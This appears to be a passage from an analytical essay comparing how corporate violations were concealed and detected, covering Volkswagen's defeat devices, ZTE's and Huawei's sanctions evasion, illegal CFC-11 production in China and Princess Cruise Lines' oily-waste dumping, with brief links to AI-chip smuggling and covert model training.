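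On 30 March 2014 the team presented its data at a workshop on real-world emissions. Volkswagen employees learned of the results around that time, and CARB and the EPA began asking the company to explain them. The team's May report identified the cars only as Vehicles A, B and C. The university later confirmed, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens.

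Volkswagen kept the software hidden for another 17 months before admitting to it on 3 September 2015. The EPA made the violation public on 18 September and announced a week later that it would add screening for defeat devices to its checks.

The researchers could rent or borrow the cars like anyone else, so they didn't need a search warrant, an informant or access to Volkswagen's software. They were also lucky, because the ICCT had asked for three cars with particular exhaust systems and two happened to be Volkswagens. If the team had tested only BMWs, it might have reported that American diesels were fairly clean.

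### Penalties and trials

Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and agreed to another $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It also accepted an independent monitor for up to three years. The federal sentencing guidelines set the range for the criminal fine at $17 billion to $34 billion. Prosecutors took about 20% off the lower figure because the company had cooperated. They then subtracted $11 billion that Volkswagen had already agreed to spend on compensating customers and reducing NOx pollution.

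Volkswagen paid more than $20 billion in penalties and compensation in the United States, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026). That is about $34,000 for every affected car sold there, more than a new diesel Jetta cost. Germany also fined the company more than a billion euros.

The cases against individuals have taken much longer to resolve. American and German courts have sentenced some former employees to prison. In May 2025, after almost four years of hearings, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. It sentenced two to several years in prison and gave the other two suspended sentences. Appeals are pending.

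The trial of Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, began in September 2024 but stopped after a few days because he had an accident. The court has since suspended the case because he is unfit to stand trial. Winterkorn denies any criminal responsibility.

Two more fraud trials in Braunschweig began in November 2025 and April 2026. Another was due to open on 2 November 2026, but one of its three defendants did not appear, citing his health, and the court had to try again to open it. That case originally involved eleven suspects, but prosecutors dropped the proceedings against eight in return for payments. One of the eight, a former head of Volkswagen's American business, reportedly paid €48,500.

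The court scheduled a trial of seven other former managers and employees for 24 November. It should be the last of the larger fraud trials, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselaffäre* (2026). Both November cases have hearings scheduled through the end of 2028, 22 years after the meeting at which Volkswagen approved the software. The defendants are accused of helping to develop the software or failing to stop it, and are presumed innocent unless a conviction becomes final.

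### Truck engines before and after

Other companies had done this before Volkswagen, which had itself faced a similar accusation. In 1974 it paid $120,000 to settle an EPA lawsuit over defeat devices in four of its 1973 models, according to Carder and colleagues.

A much larger case followed in October 1998, when seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled with the US government. The government accused them of selling 1.3 million engines with software that kept NOx emissions within limits in the official test but allowed higher emissions during steady motorway driving. The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, about $64 an engine. The full settlement was worth about $1 billion, or roughly $770 an engine, and much of that went towards making engines cleaner.

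That precedent may help explain why Volkswagen's managers took such a risk in 2006. Suppose the software earned the company an extra $3,000 on each car. With a penalty of $34,000 a car, cheating would be profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught was below about 9%, but with a penalty of $770, it would be profitable even if the company was certain to get caught. The managers could not know that the eventual cost would be so much higher than in 1998.

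The 1998 settlement also changed how regulators checked trucks. *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (Kappanna, 2015) traces the emissions standards for trucks in actual use to that agreement. Kappanna was also one of the West Virginia researchers who tested the Volkswagens. At the time of those tests, American regulators required road checks for heavy vehicles but not for cars. They still relied on laboratory tests for cars, although the government had learned that engine makers could program their products around such tests.

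The 1998 settlement did not end such cases among engine makers. In January 2024 Cummins, one of the seven companies in that settlement, agreed to pay $1.675 billion, the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act. The government alleged that about 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from the 2013 to 2019 model years had Cummins engines with defeat devices, and that about 330,000 others had emission-control functions that the company had failed to disclose. Cummins did not admit wrongdoing.

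## Hidden sales through front companies: ZTE and Huawei

Researchers could find Volkswagen's violation by driving its cars. Testing the American routers and servers that ZTE sent to Iran would have revealed nothing wrong, because they were ordinary products and the violation was sending them there. Proving it required evidence that connected an American part, an Iranian buyer and ZTE. Contracts, invoices and shipping papers showed that connection, so ZTE tried to put another company's name on them. A company that lends its name in this way is called a front company.

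ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017. It also admitted every allegation in the charging letter attached to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*. The bureau enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department. A New York jury convicted Huawei in November 2026, but the company denies wrongdoing and plans to appeal.

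### Why American law reached a Chinese company

US export rules still apply to American goods after their first sale abroad, so a Chinese company that buys an American router and sends it to Iran is "re-exporting" it and needs a US licence. The rules also cover foreign-made equipment if American content makes up more than a set share of its value.

Treasury rules barred the supply of almost any goods, technology or services from the United States to Iran without a licence. The ban covered supply through a third country if the supplier knew or had reason to know that the items were bound for Iran. It also covered parts that a manufacturer would build into products meant mainly for Iran. ZTE never applied for a licence because it knew that it would almost certainly not get one.

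The United States could enforce these rules against ZTE because ZTE depended on American suppliers. In 2011 ZTE's legal department listed the dangers as large fines, prison for senior managers and being put on a blacklist that would stop the company from buying American products. Some of those managers also sat on the board of ZTE's US subsidiary. A Chinese company that bought nothing from the United States would have faced much less risk.

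### A front company that suppliers didn't trust

In late 2010 ZTE signed two large contracts in Iran. The first, on 22 November, was with a company later known as Rightel, which wanted a new mobile network in Tehran and eight other cities. Rightel placed its first order a month later, for about $165 million. The second contract, on 28 December, was with the Telecommunications Company of Iran (TCI), the country's largest internet provider. It had a stated value of about $130 million and included a surveillance function. A consortium owned or controlled by the Iranian Revolutionary Guards held a majority stake in TCI.

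American equipment made up only a small part of this business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions* values the American items ZTE shipped to Iran over six years at about $32 million. But the networks relied on American routers, servers and databases that ZTE was forbidden to ship to Iran, and the Iranian companies would not have signed without them.

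Each contract had four signatories: the Iranian customer, ZTE, ZTE's Iranian subsidiary and a company called Beijing 8 Star, or 8S. Two ZTE employees had set up 8S in 2009, and ZTE funded and controlled it. On paper, ZTE would provide equipment it had developed itself, while 8S would provide "relevant third-party equipment", which mostly meant the American parts. Investigators who traced those parts would find 8S, which looked independent of ZTE.

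The plan soon failed. Other companies declined to deal with 8S because it had no credit history, no record of past business and no reputation even in China. ZTE Kangxun, a ZTE subsidiary, took over the buying, and 8S shipped only the less sensitive goods. After 8S ran into more trouble, ZTE usually shipped the American parts itself, because it thought customs officers were less likely to stop its containers than those of an unknown firm.

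8S was useful to ZTE because it had no visible history, but suppliers distrusted it for the same reason. A new front company can probably buy a few computers without attracting much attention, but equipping a national phone network takes orders so large that suppliers want to know who will pay.

ZTE packed the American parts among its own products and left them off the customs declarations. But it included them on the packing lists inside the containers, presumably because the people unpacking them in Iran had to know what they had received. The list for one shipment in July 2011 was 907 pages long. Anyone who compared a packing list with the customs declaration could see that the declaration was false.

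### The project team of 2011

In 2011, ZTE's staff recognised that the arrangement gave the company little protection. They wrote in an internal proposal on "risk avoidance" that the contracts assigned the American parts to 8S, but ZTE was exporting them to Iran directly, which would "easily lead to the U.S. Government's notice and investigation". They proposed adding more intermediaries so that ZTE would appear to have no trading relationship with Iran.

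Around the beginning of September, four senior executives, including the chief executive, signed a report by the legal department that set up project teams for business with embargoed countries. The report named more than 70 employees from more than 20 departments to the teams. It also created an award of about $64,000 to encourage them to complete their assignments. To illustrate the risks, the lawyers cited Chinese companies that the United States had blacklisted and a Chinese executive whom an American court had sentenced to a long prison term.

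These executives resemble Becker's calculating offenders far more than Daihatsu's test staff did, because they had read a description of the likely penalties and chose to improve the concealment. Writing the plan down was also dangerous, since the Commerce Department later obtained and published both documents. But ZTE would have struggled to coordinate 20 departments without putting some of it in writing.

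### The packing list reaches Reuters

On 22 March 2012, about 26 months into the scheme, the Reuters journalist Steve Stecklow reported that ZTE had sold TCI a system for monitoring phone and internet traffic. *Lesson Learned or Business as Usual?* (Goodson and Lincy, 2017) describes the key evidence, the 907-page packing list, which named products from HP, Microsoft, Cisco, Dell, Oracle and Symantec.

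The American companies opened internal inquiries, and the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the FBI began investigations. Commerce also served a subpoena on ZTE's US subsidiary. ZTE slowed its shipments to Iran and suspended them in May.

The subsidiary's general counsel, Ashley Yablon, then explained to the FBI what the papers meant. Yablon described a contract that set out how ZTE would get around the embargo, and said that colleagues had discussed hiding evidence. In July 2012 The Smoking Gun, a website that publishes legal documents, posted an FBI affidavit containing this account while Yablon still worked at ZTE.

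ZTE still didn't know how Reuters had learned about the sales, so it restricted information inside the company. By 2014, its sales system no longer showed the names of Iranian customers.

### Far East Cable

ZTE suspended its shipments before finishing the work it had promised in Iran. By April 2013, TCI had paid at least $68 million, about half of its contract's original value. ZTE had also agreed to provide 85% of the financing under the Rightel contract. That summer a group of executives and company lawyers travelled to Iran to assess the projects. The lawyers opposed resuming shipments, but ZTE made plans to resume them in November, after a meeting of senior managers chaired by the chief executive.

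This time ZTE looked for an established company that already sold to Iran. It chose Far East Cable, a Chinese firm that appears in the charging letter only as "Chinese Company A". In December 2013 the two signed an agreement that supposedly covered sales within China. Far East Cable then signed its own contracts with the Iranian customers, TCI (about $95 million) and Rightel (about $94 million).

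ZTE bought or made the equipment and removed its name from the packages. Far East Cable collected them from ZTE's warehouse and shipped them to Iran. Goodson and Lincy count 34 consignments that ZTE prepared between January 2014 and January 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the shipments included American equipment starting in July 2014.

Far East Cable avoided 8S's main weakness because it never needed to win the trust of American suppliers. The suppliers kept selling to ZTE, a customer they knew, and had no dealings with Far East Cable, which exported the goods. Customs officers dealt with an established Chinese exporter.

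But ZTE was still involved in the payments. Far East Cable's contract required Rightel to open a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay a seller once the seller presents the agreed documents) in ZTE's favour. A bank that handled it would have had reason to ask why an Iranian company was paying a firm that was supposedly selling it nothing. ZTE's chairman also met Iranian officials and Rightel's chief executive in November 2014 to seek more business, which could have exposed the presence in Iran that ZTE was trying to hide.

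The new scheme ran for about two years while ZTE was already under investigation. ZTE hid it by lying to investigators and having a team remove the sales from its databases. In March 2016 the Commerce Department put ZTE on its Entity List, a blacklist that restricts access to American goods. The evasion that ZTE later admitted ended around 6 April, and its settlement protects it from further action over violations that it disclosed in writing from that date on. ZTE therefore seems to have started confessing within a month of being blacklisted, after four years under investigation without doing so.

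### The charges and penalties

The Commerce Department charged ZTE with 380 violations, but only one, a conspiracy charge, covers the Iran scheme as a whole. Another 283 concern shipments to North Korea between February 2010 and June 2015. ZTE built American components into telecoms equipment and handed it over in China to representatives of a North Korean state company, knowing it would go to North Korea by road. The remaining 96 charges concern evasion between 2014 and 2016, including false statements and destroyed records. The count thus depends heavily on how officials divide up the conduct, so it would be a poor way to compare ZTE with other companies.

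| Authority | Penalty | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Criminal fine | $287.0 million |
| Justice Department | Criminal forfeiture | $143.5 million |
| Commerce Department | Civil penalty, excluding the suspended part | $361.0 million |
| Treasury Department | Civil penalty | $100.9 million |
| All three | Total | $892.4 million |

The total penalty was about 28 times the value of the American goods that ZTE had shipped to Iran. It was also about three times the combined value of Rightel's first order and the original TCI contract, so ZTE almost certainly lost money on the scheme. Commerce suspended a further $300 million, which ZTE would owe if it broke the settlement.

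ZTE also had to accept an independent monitor for three years and provide six audits of its compliance. Goodson and Lincy doubted this would be enough. ZTE had removed only a handful of the officials directly implicated, and the settlement allowed it to withhold documents that China considered state secrets.

Commerce had also imposed, but suspended, a seven-year ban on ZTE taking part in any trade in American exports. It activated the ban in April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved. ZTE had been able to absorb the fines of 2017, but it could not operate without American parts, and within weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations. Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership.

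### Huawei, Skycom and the banks

Prosecutors said that Huawei controlled Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, while presenting it to banks as a separate firm. This mattered because international payments in dollars usually pass through the United States, so a foreign bank that moved dollars for an Iranian project could break American sanctions without realising it. The 2018 indictment accused Huawei of misleading HSBC, Standard Chartered and BNP Paribas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China's Huawei convicted in US trial over concealing Iran business from banks*.

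Reuters helped expose this case as well. In 2012 and 2013 it reported that Skycom had offered HP equipment to an Iranian mobile operator, and that Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, had served on Skycom's board. The prosecutor Meredith Arfa told jurors that Huawei's banks began to question its Iranian operations after the media did. Meng met an HSBC banker in 2013 and described Skycom as a business partner of Huawei.

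Canada arrested Meng in December 2018 at the request of the United States. She fought extradition until September 2021, when she signed an agreement under which prosecutors deferred and later dropped the charges. In a statement attached to the agreement, she accepted that Huawei had controlled Skycom, that Skycom's employees were really Huawei's, that Huawei had done business in Iran illegally, and that what she had told HSBC was untrue. Prosecutors showed the statement to the jury in 2026. It is the closest thing to a confession in the case, but it came from Meng, and Huawei has not pleaded guilty.

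The trial opened in September 2026. The first witness, Parham Baheshti, encountered Huawei in 2009 while working for a small Iranian internet company. Baheshti testified to having given the US government information about dealings with Huawei (Neumeister, 2026, *Racketeering conspiracy trial against Chinese tech giant Huawei begins in New York*). Jurors also heard days of testimony about the money trail from the Iranian unit, "or lack thereof", according to Law360's *Iran Money Trail Takes Center Stage At Huawei's RICO Trial*.

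Huawei's lawyers answered that HSBC and the other banks had known about Huawei's business in Iran and were competing to have it as a client. If that was true, Huawei could hardly have deceived them. The lawyers also argued that prosecutors had presented misconduct by a few of Huawei's more than 200,000 employees as a company-wide conspiracy.

On 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) reports convictions for violating Iran sanctions, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, and that the jury also convicted three subsidiaries. The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiring to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that treated the whole company as a criminal enterprise.

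*Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports that Huawei may have to pay billions of dollars when the court sentences it in September 2027. No individual stood trial. Huawei said the charges on which the jury convicted it were "without legal or factual merit", in a statement quoted in *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026).

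The Huawei verdict establishes less than ZTE's plea. ZTE accepted a detailed account of its conduct, while the jurors returned a verdict on each count without explaining which of the prosecution's claims they believed. An appeal could also overturn the convictions. Still, the jury convicted Huawei of bank fraud after hearing the argument that the banks already knew.

The case also suggests that blacklisting works only on companies that cannot replace what they lose. ZTE nearly collapsed within weeks of its ban. Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and tightened the restrictions in 2020, but Huawei still reported revenue of about $126 billion for 2025.

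### What the outsiders knew

A company that sells through a front has to deal with outsiders, many of whom need accurate information to do their jobs. The customer in Iran needed a correct packing list, and ZTE's suppliers wanted to know who was buying. Banks had to know whose money they were moving, and lawyers needed the facts to advise or defend the company. ZTE and Huawei could mislead some of these people, but each false statement created a risk that someone would compare it with a true one. ZTE's customs forms contradicted its packing lists, and Huawei's description of Skycom as a partner was hard to reconcile with Meng's former seat on Skycom's board.

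Many outsiders were involved, but this did not lead to quick exposure because most of them knew only a small part of the scheme and had little reason to investigate the rest. By September 2011, American companies had sent ZTE inquiries that its lawyers saw as a risk of detection, yet the shipments continued. Banks may even have a reason not to ask questions, if Huawei's lawyers were right that banks were competing for the company's business. In both cases, journalists put together facts that suppliers and banks had not, and their articles prompted others to investigate.

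Authorities could take much longer to respond to hidden sales than it took to discover them. ZTE pleaded guilty five years after Reuters first reported its Iranian sales, and Huawei was convicted almost 14 years after Reuters first wrote about Skycom. A company that cares mainly about the next few years may value such a delay almost as much as secrecy.

ZTE's experience also shows how selection bias could mislead regulators. ZTE corrected 8S's most obvious faults after one exposure, and the improved scheme lasted two years under investigation. A company that had never attracted attention and used an experienced go-between from the start might never have been caught.

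### Smuggled AI chips

Smugglers of restricted AI chips now use the same methods. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misstated the goods and their recipients. Prosecutors alleged that others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The congressional questions to Nvidia's chief executive about Megaspeed suggest that such diversion may still be happening.

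These cases concern illegal trade in chips, not illegal training. But a company training a model at a secret site would also need chips that nobody could trace to it, so it would face the same problem as ZTE. A new front company would invite questions if it placed a $300 million order. An established partner would attract fewer questions, but its staff would have to know at least part of the secret.

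Taking a chip apart can also reveal a hidden supplier. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found silicon made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC informed the US government and, according to Reuters, stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which had ordered a chip that matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the United States blacklisted it in January 2025.

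TechInsights could do this because it had the processor in its laboratory, much as the West Virginia researchers had Volkswagen's cars. Someone who obtained a model trained on smuggled chips would learn far less about where the chips came from, because the model consists of numbers and the chips stay in the data centre.

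## Hidden production: when there is no product to test

Volkswagen hid its violation in a product, diesel cars that outsiders could buy and test. In hidden production, a company breaks the rules in how it makes or runs something, as it would in a covert training run, and its customers may receive nothing that reveals the violation. Investigators then have to watch the site, trace what goes in or comes out, or find someone who works there.

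Concealed production varies widely in how much evidence escapes. Factories in eastern China that worked with a banned gas leaked some of it into the air, where scientists thousands of kilometres away could measure it. Engineers on a cruise ship pumped oily waste into the sea for eight years, and the authorities learned of it only when a new crew member told them.

### A gas that should have been disappearing

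Manufacturers once used the synthetic gas CFC-11 to form the bubbles in insulating foam. Because it destroys the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, required countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their production to the treaty's secretariat, and they had reported almost none since 2006.

CFC-11 emissions continued after production stopped because old foam leaks the gas for decades. In 2008 the world's foams and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of it, which scientists call the "bank". Emissions should fall as the bank slowly empties.

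Scientists can estimate the world's total emissions without visiting a factory, because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and breaks down at a known, slow rate. In simplified form,

E = ΔB + B / τ

where E is a year's emissions, B the amount of the gas in the air, ΔB the change in that amount over the year, and τ the gas's average lifetime, about 57.5 years. With no emissions at all, the amount in the air would fall by about 1.7% a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by about 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing roughly half of what broke down.

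The decline should then have sped up, but it slowed to about 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016.

More emissions were one possible cause, but the atmosphere might also have been destroying less of the gas, or winds might have been moving it around differently. Members of the research team were still raising that possibility at conferences in 2016.

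Two further measurements pointed to a new source. Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere and takes time to spread south, so higher emissions widen the difference in concentration between the hemispheres. That difference grew by 50% after 2012, and in the team's simulations, changes in the winds alone could not produce such an increase. The second measurement came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives polluted air from eastern Asia in autumn. Since at least 2009, samples high in one common industrial gas had usually been high in another, and after 2012 they also contained extra CFC-11.

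In the simulations, unusual air movements also explained some of the slowdown, so the true increase in emissions might have been only half the simple estimate.

Montzka and colleagues then considered innocent sources. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from their insulation, but this should have happened first in the developed countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, and American emissions had been falling. If old foam and equipment were responsible, the CFC-11 still in them would have had to be leaking at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. Chemical plants can also make a little CFC-11 by accident, but they should capture or destroy most of it. This left unreported new production as the explanation, but the researchers had reached it by elimination and had not identified a factory, company or country.

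### From the air to the factories

Hawaii is too far from Asia to show where a plume of gas began. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from much closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind blows from an industrial region, the concentration of the gas at these stations rises briefly. The researchers used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out which pattern of emissions on the ground would best explain the readings.

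The researchers traced part of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They reported in Dialogue Earth that emissions there were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before 2013. That is about half of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, because large parts of the world have no station close enough, as explained in *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) by NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks. The margins of error are wide, so the unexplained part could be much smaller than half, or larger.

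Weather models could narrow the search to a province but not to a company. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had already found companies by sending undercover investigators to talk to foam makers. In June 2018, about a month after Montzka and colleagues published, the EIA identified eight companies in four provinces that were using CFC-11, and the *New York Times* corroborated its findings, according to BusinessGreen's *Mysterious emissions of banned greenhouse gas traced to Chinese factories*. By July the EIA had evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces, according to its report *Blowing It* (2018).

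The interviews explained why foam makers used CFC-11, which air samples could not do. The foam makers said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. Some produced it themselves and others bought it from factories in undisclosed locations, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. The saving was modest, at about $150 a tonne, and they sometimes kept legal chemicals on hand only to show inspectors (both details are from PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*, 2018).

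The EIA calculated that use on the scale the companies described could explain most of the extra emissions. This is weaker evidence than the air measurements, because the EIA was extrapolating from a small number of companies, and an executive who is breaking the law has an obvious reason to say that everyone else does too. But the EIA later obtained foam samples from companies it had investigated, and laboratory tests confirmed CFC-11 in them, as it announced in *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*.

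As those tests showed, hidden production can still leave a product to test. The factories that made the CFC-11 were hidden, but the foam was an ordinary commercial product, and a laboratory could have found the gas in it years earlier. Few people had reason to test building insulation for a gas that had supposedly gone out of production. Investigators learned from the air measurements which product to suspect.

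### Five years to discovery

Emissions began rising in about 2013, and the public learned of it in May 2018, so the secret lasted about five years. Much of the delay came from the method, because scientists were looking for a small change in a quantity that moves by about 1% a year and needed several years of readings to separate it from the weather. The journal then took six months to review and publish the paper.

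China's authorities then quickly inspected factories and reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production plants. But they found only very small amounts of banned substances compared with what the air measurements implied, according to the science news service idw. Either the inspectors missed most of the production or most of it had stopped before they arrived.

Emissions had fallen back by 2019. The figures below are from NOAA, in tonnes a year. Its global estimate for the early years is slightly higher than the one published in 2018.

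| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| Peak years, from 2014 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the studies and investigations with prompting the Chinese crackdown. The timing mostly supports this, but emissions of two related gases suggest that the decline began earlier. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce another banned gas, CFC-12, alongside it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, which is further evidence of new production, since old foam would not release carbon tetrachloride. Emissions of both gases then fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, so production was probably declining during 2017 and 2018. Some factories may have stopped before the public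 knew about the emissions.

Air measurements were also much less useful for estimating how much CFC-11 the factories had made, because monitoring stations detect only what leaks, and most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years. NOAA estimates that unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank of CFC-11 not yet released.

### The magic pipe

Princess Cruise Lines, a subsidiary of Carnival, hid a much smaller operation. Water collects at the bottom of a ship's hull and mixes with oil dripping from the engines. The crew has to get rid of this oily water regularly. They can incinerate it, clean it and pump it into the sea, or pay to unload it in port.

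International rules allow the last option only if the water contains no more than 15 parts of oil per million. The water must first pass through a separator that removes oil and a monitor that stops the flow if too much remains. The crew must also log every transfer in an Oil Record Book. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2016), which sets out the charges against Princess, states that Coast Guard inspectors rely on this book and on what the crew tells them.

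The *Caribbean Princess*, which could carry more than 3,000 passengers, had two separators and three monitors. The last monitor was locked in a metal cage beside a meter that recorded how much water went overboard. In a statement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Princess Cruise Lines admitted that its engineers got around all of this equipment and explained how.

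They used a bypass, which sailors call a "magic pipe", to send oily water into the system for waste water from showers, kitchens and laundry. That system had no oil monitor and emptied into the sea automatically once the ship was more than four nautical miles from land. Meanwhile, the engineers ran clean seawater through the separator and the locked meter, so that the meter recorded a discharge of about the right size. The cage protected the meter from tampering, but the engineers didn't need to tamper with it, because it was correctly measuring the seawater.

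The illegal discharges began in 2005, a year after the ship entered service, and became regular and frequent in 2011. The engineers used several arrangements of hoses and pumps, and installed the final pipe in 2013 because it was easier to reach than the previous one. At least two chief engineers knew about the discharges or ordered them.

The motive seems to have been to save a small amount of money. In August 2013 a senior engineer suggested unloading a tank of oily water onto a barge in France, where the ship was already due to unload other waste. The chief engineer refused, reportedly because it would cost too much and his superior on shore would not want to pay. Other engineers had nicknamed him with an Italian expression for a stingy person.

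### Inspections and a circular check

The US Coast Guard inspected the *Caribbean Princess* eleven times between May 2010 and February 2013. The ship had a false Oil Record Book ready each time, and none of the inspections exposed the discharges. An inspector who compared the book with the locked meter would have found that they agreed.

Princess's own checks had the same weakness. Environmental officers on its ships compared the Oil Record Book with data from the locked meter, but the engineers had used that same data to write the book. So for years, across the whole fleet, the officers found little except arithmetic mistakes.

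Better evidence was on board all along, because on every four-hour watch a crew member measured the tank levels and wrote them down by hand. These sheets showed the oily water disappearing from its tank, much as ZTE's packing lists showed what its customs forms left out. Most of the environmental officers never looked at the measurements, and some may not have known they existed.

### The new engineer

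On 26 August 2013, about 23 nautical miles off the English coast, the crew pumped out another tank. The chief engineer and his deputy directed the work, and five others helped. An uninvolved engineer, on only his second three-month contract with Princess, walked past and saw the hose.

He came back and photographed and filmed the pipe with his phone. In the control room, he photographed a computer graph showing that the tank had lost 45 cubic metres in an hour and 40 minutes. The separator could process at most five cubic metres an hour, or about eight in that time. The graph overstated the loss because nobody had updated the computer after a change to the tank, but the real loss of about 16 cubic metres was still twice what the separator could have processed.

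The engineer resigned when the ship reached Southampton and gave his evidence to Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency. His photographs were essential, because the ship's officers had heard that inspectors were coming and had removed the pipe. British officials passed the case to the US Coast Guard. When American investigators boarded the ship in Houston in March 2014, people who had used an earlier bypass told them where to find one of its valves, which was full of black oil. That valve had been in place during several of the earlier inspections, but an inspector who didn't know its purpose would have had little reason to open it.

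The investigation also found illegal practices on four other Princess ships. Their engineers had diluted oily water with seawater to keep the monitors from stopping the flow, and had let spilled waste water from the engine rooms go overboard without treatment. Many crew members knew about these practices, which had gone on for years.

In December 2016 Princess agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies and pay $40 million, the largest criminal penalty ever for deliberate pollution from a ship. The court sentenced the company in April 2017 and awarded $1 million to the engineer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*.

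### Preparing for the auditors

The sentence included five years of probation. Carnival ships that called at American ports had to follow an environmental plan, with regular audits by an outside firm and a court-appointed monitor.

Carnival began sending teams to its ships before the audits, without telling the court, partly so that the auditors would find fewer problems. Judge Patricia Seitz learned of this in December 2017 and ordered the company to stop, but it soon started a second undisclosed programme. In 2019 Princess and Carnival admitted six violations of probation and paid another $20 million, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty* reports. The other violations included falsifying training records on two ships and dumping plastic in Bahamian waters.

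Princess pleaded guilty to breaching its probation again in January 2022 and paid another $1 million. The court had required an independent office for internal investigations, but management limited what the investigators could examine and delayed their reports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of Probation* quotes a letter in which the monitor and auditor blamed "a culture that seeks to minimize or avoid information that is negative".

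Even after a conviction and under court supervision, the company tried to manage what inspectors saw, but this time it failed within months rather than years. The auditors visited about 31 ships a year and inspected offices on shore, and the monitor reported directly to a judge who could order more inspections. Coast Guard officers who boarded a ship for a routine visit and read its log had nothing comparable. Advance teams help only if the company knows when the auditors are coming, which is an argument for surprise visits.

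### Traces and witnesses

CFC-11 in the air is unusually good evidence against the people who released it. It stays there for decades, so a station can detect it long after it leaves the factory. It has almost no legal source except old foam and equipment, and scientists can roughly predict how much those leak. The factories could have reduced their leaks, but they could not recover gas that had already escaped or influence the instruments in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan.

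Oily water has none of these advantages. It disperses in the sea, and ships may legally discharge water with a little oil in it, so anyone who found traces of oil behind the *Caribbean Princess* would have struggled to prove a crime. The evidence that could was on the ship, where the people responsible could remove it.

Air monitoring also worked regardless of how loyal the factories' staff were, but it could only detect large-scale production. The global estimate had an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes a year, so a single hidden plant making a few hundred tonnes would have gone unnoticed. The engineer's photographs had no such limit. They documented one discharge of 16 cubic metres, showed the place, method and equipment, and exposed it in two days.

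That speed depended on luck in hiring. Seven people took part in the discharge that day, and others had helped with earlier ones. One of the seven complained to the chief engineer afterwards but did not go to the authorities. The man who reported it had joined recently and had taken no part, so he had no false records of his own to explain. If Princess had hired someone else for that contract, the discharges could well have continued past their eighth year.

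The table below adds Volkswagen and ZTE. It shows how long each case lasted before the public or an authority learned the central facts, measured from the start of the violations or, for Volkswagen, from the approval of its software. Four exposed cases cannot show which type usually stays hidden longest.

| Type of violation | Case | What outsiders could sample | First sign | Years to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
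| Product | Volkswagen | The car, on the road | High emissions in university road tests | Nearly 9 |
| Sale | ZTE | Only ordinary goods; the proof was in the paperwork | A packing list obtained by Reuters | About 2 |
| Production | CFC-11 in China | The air, and later the foam | A slower fall in the gas's concentration | About 5 |
| Production | Princess | Almost nothing once the waste was in the sea | A new engineer's report and photographs | About 8 |

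## What firms do once a regulator starts asking

Volkswagen and ZTE both continued their violations after the first signs came to light. Volkswagen kept its software secret for 17 months after learning of the road tests, and ZTE went back to sending American equipment to Iran while the FBI was investigating it. Once a regulator starts asking questions, a company has to give specific answers to officials who may be able to check them. Lying to officials or destroying evidence is usually a crime in itself, so someone who had no part in the original violation can go to prison for hiding it.

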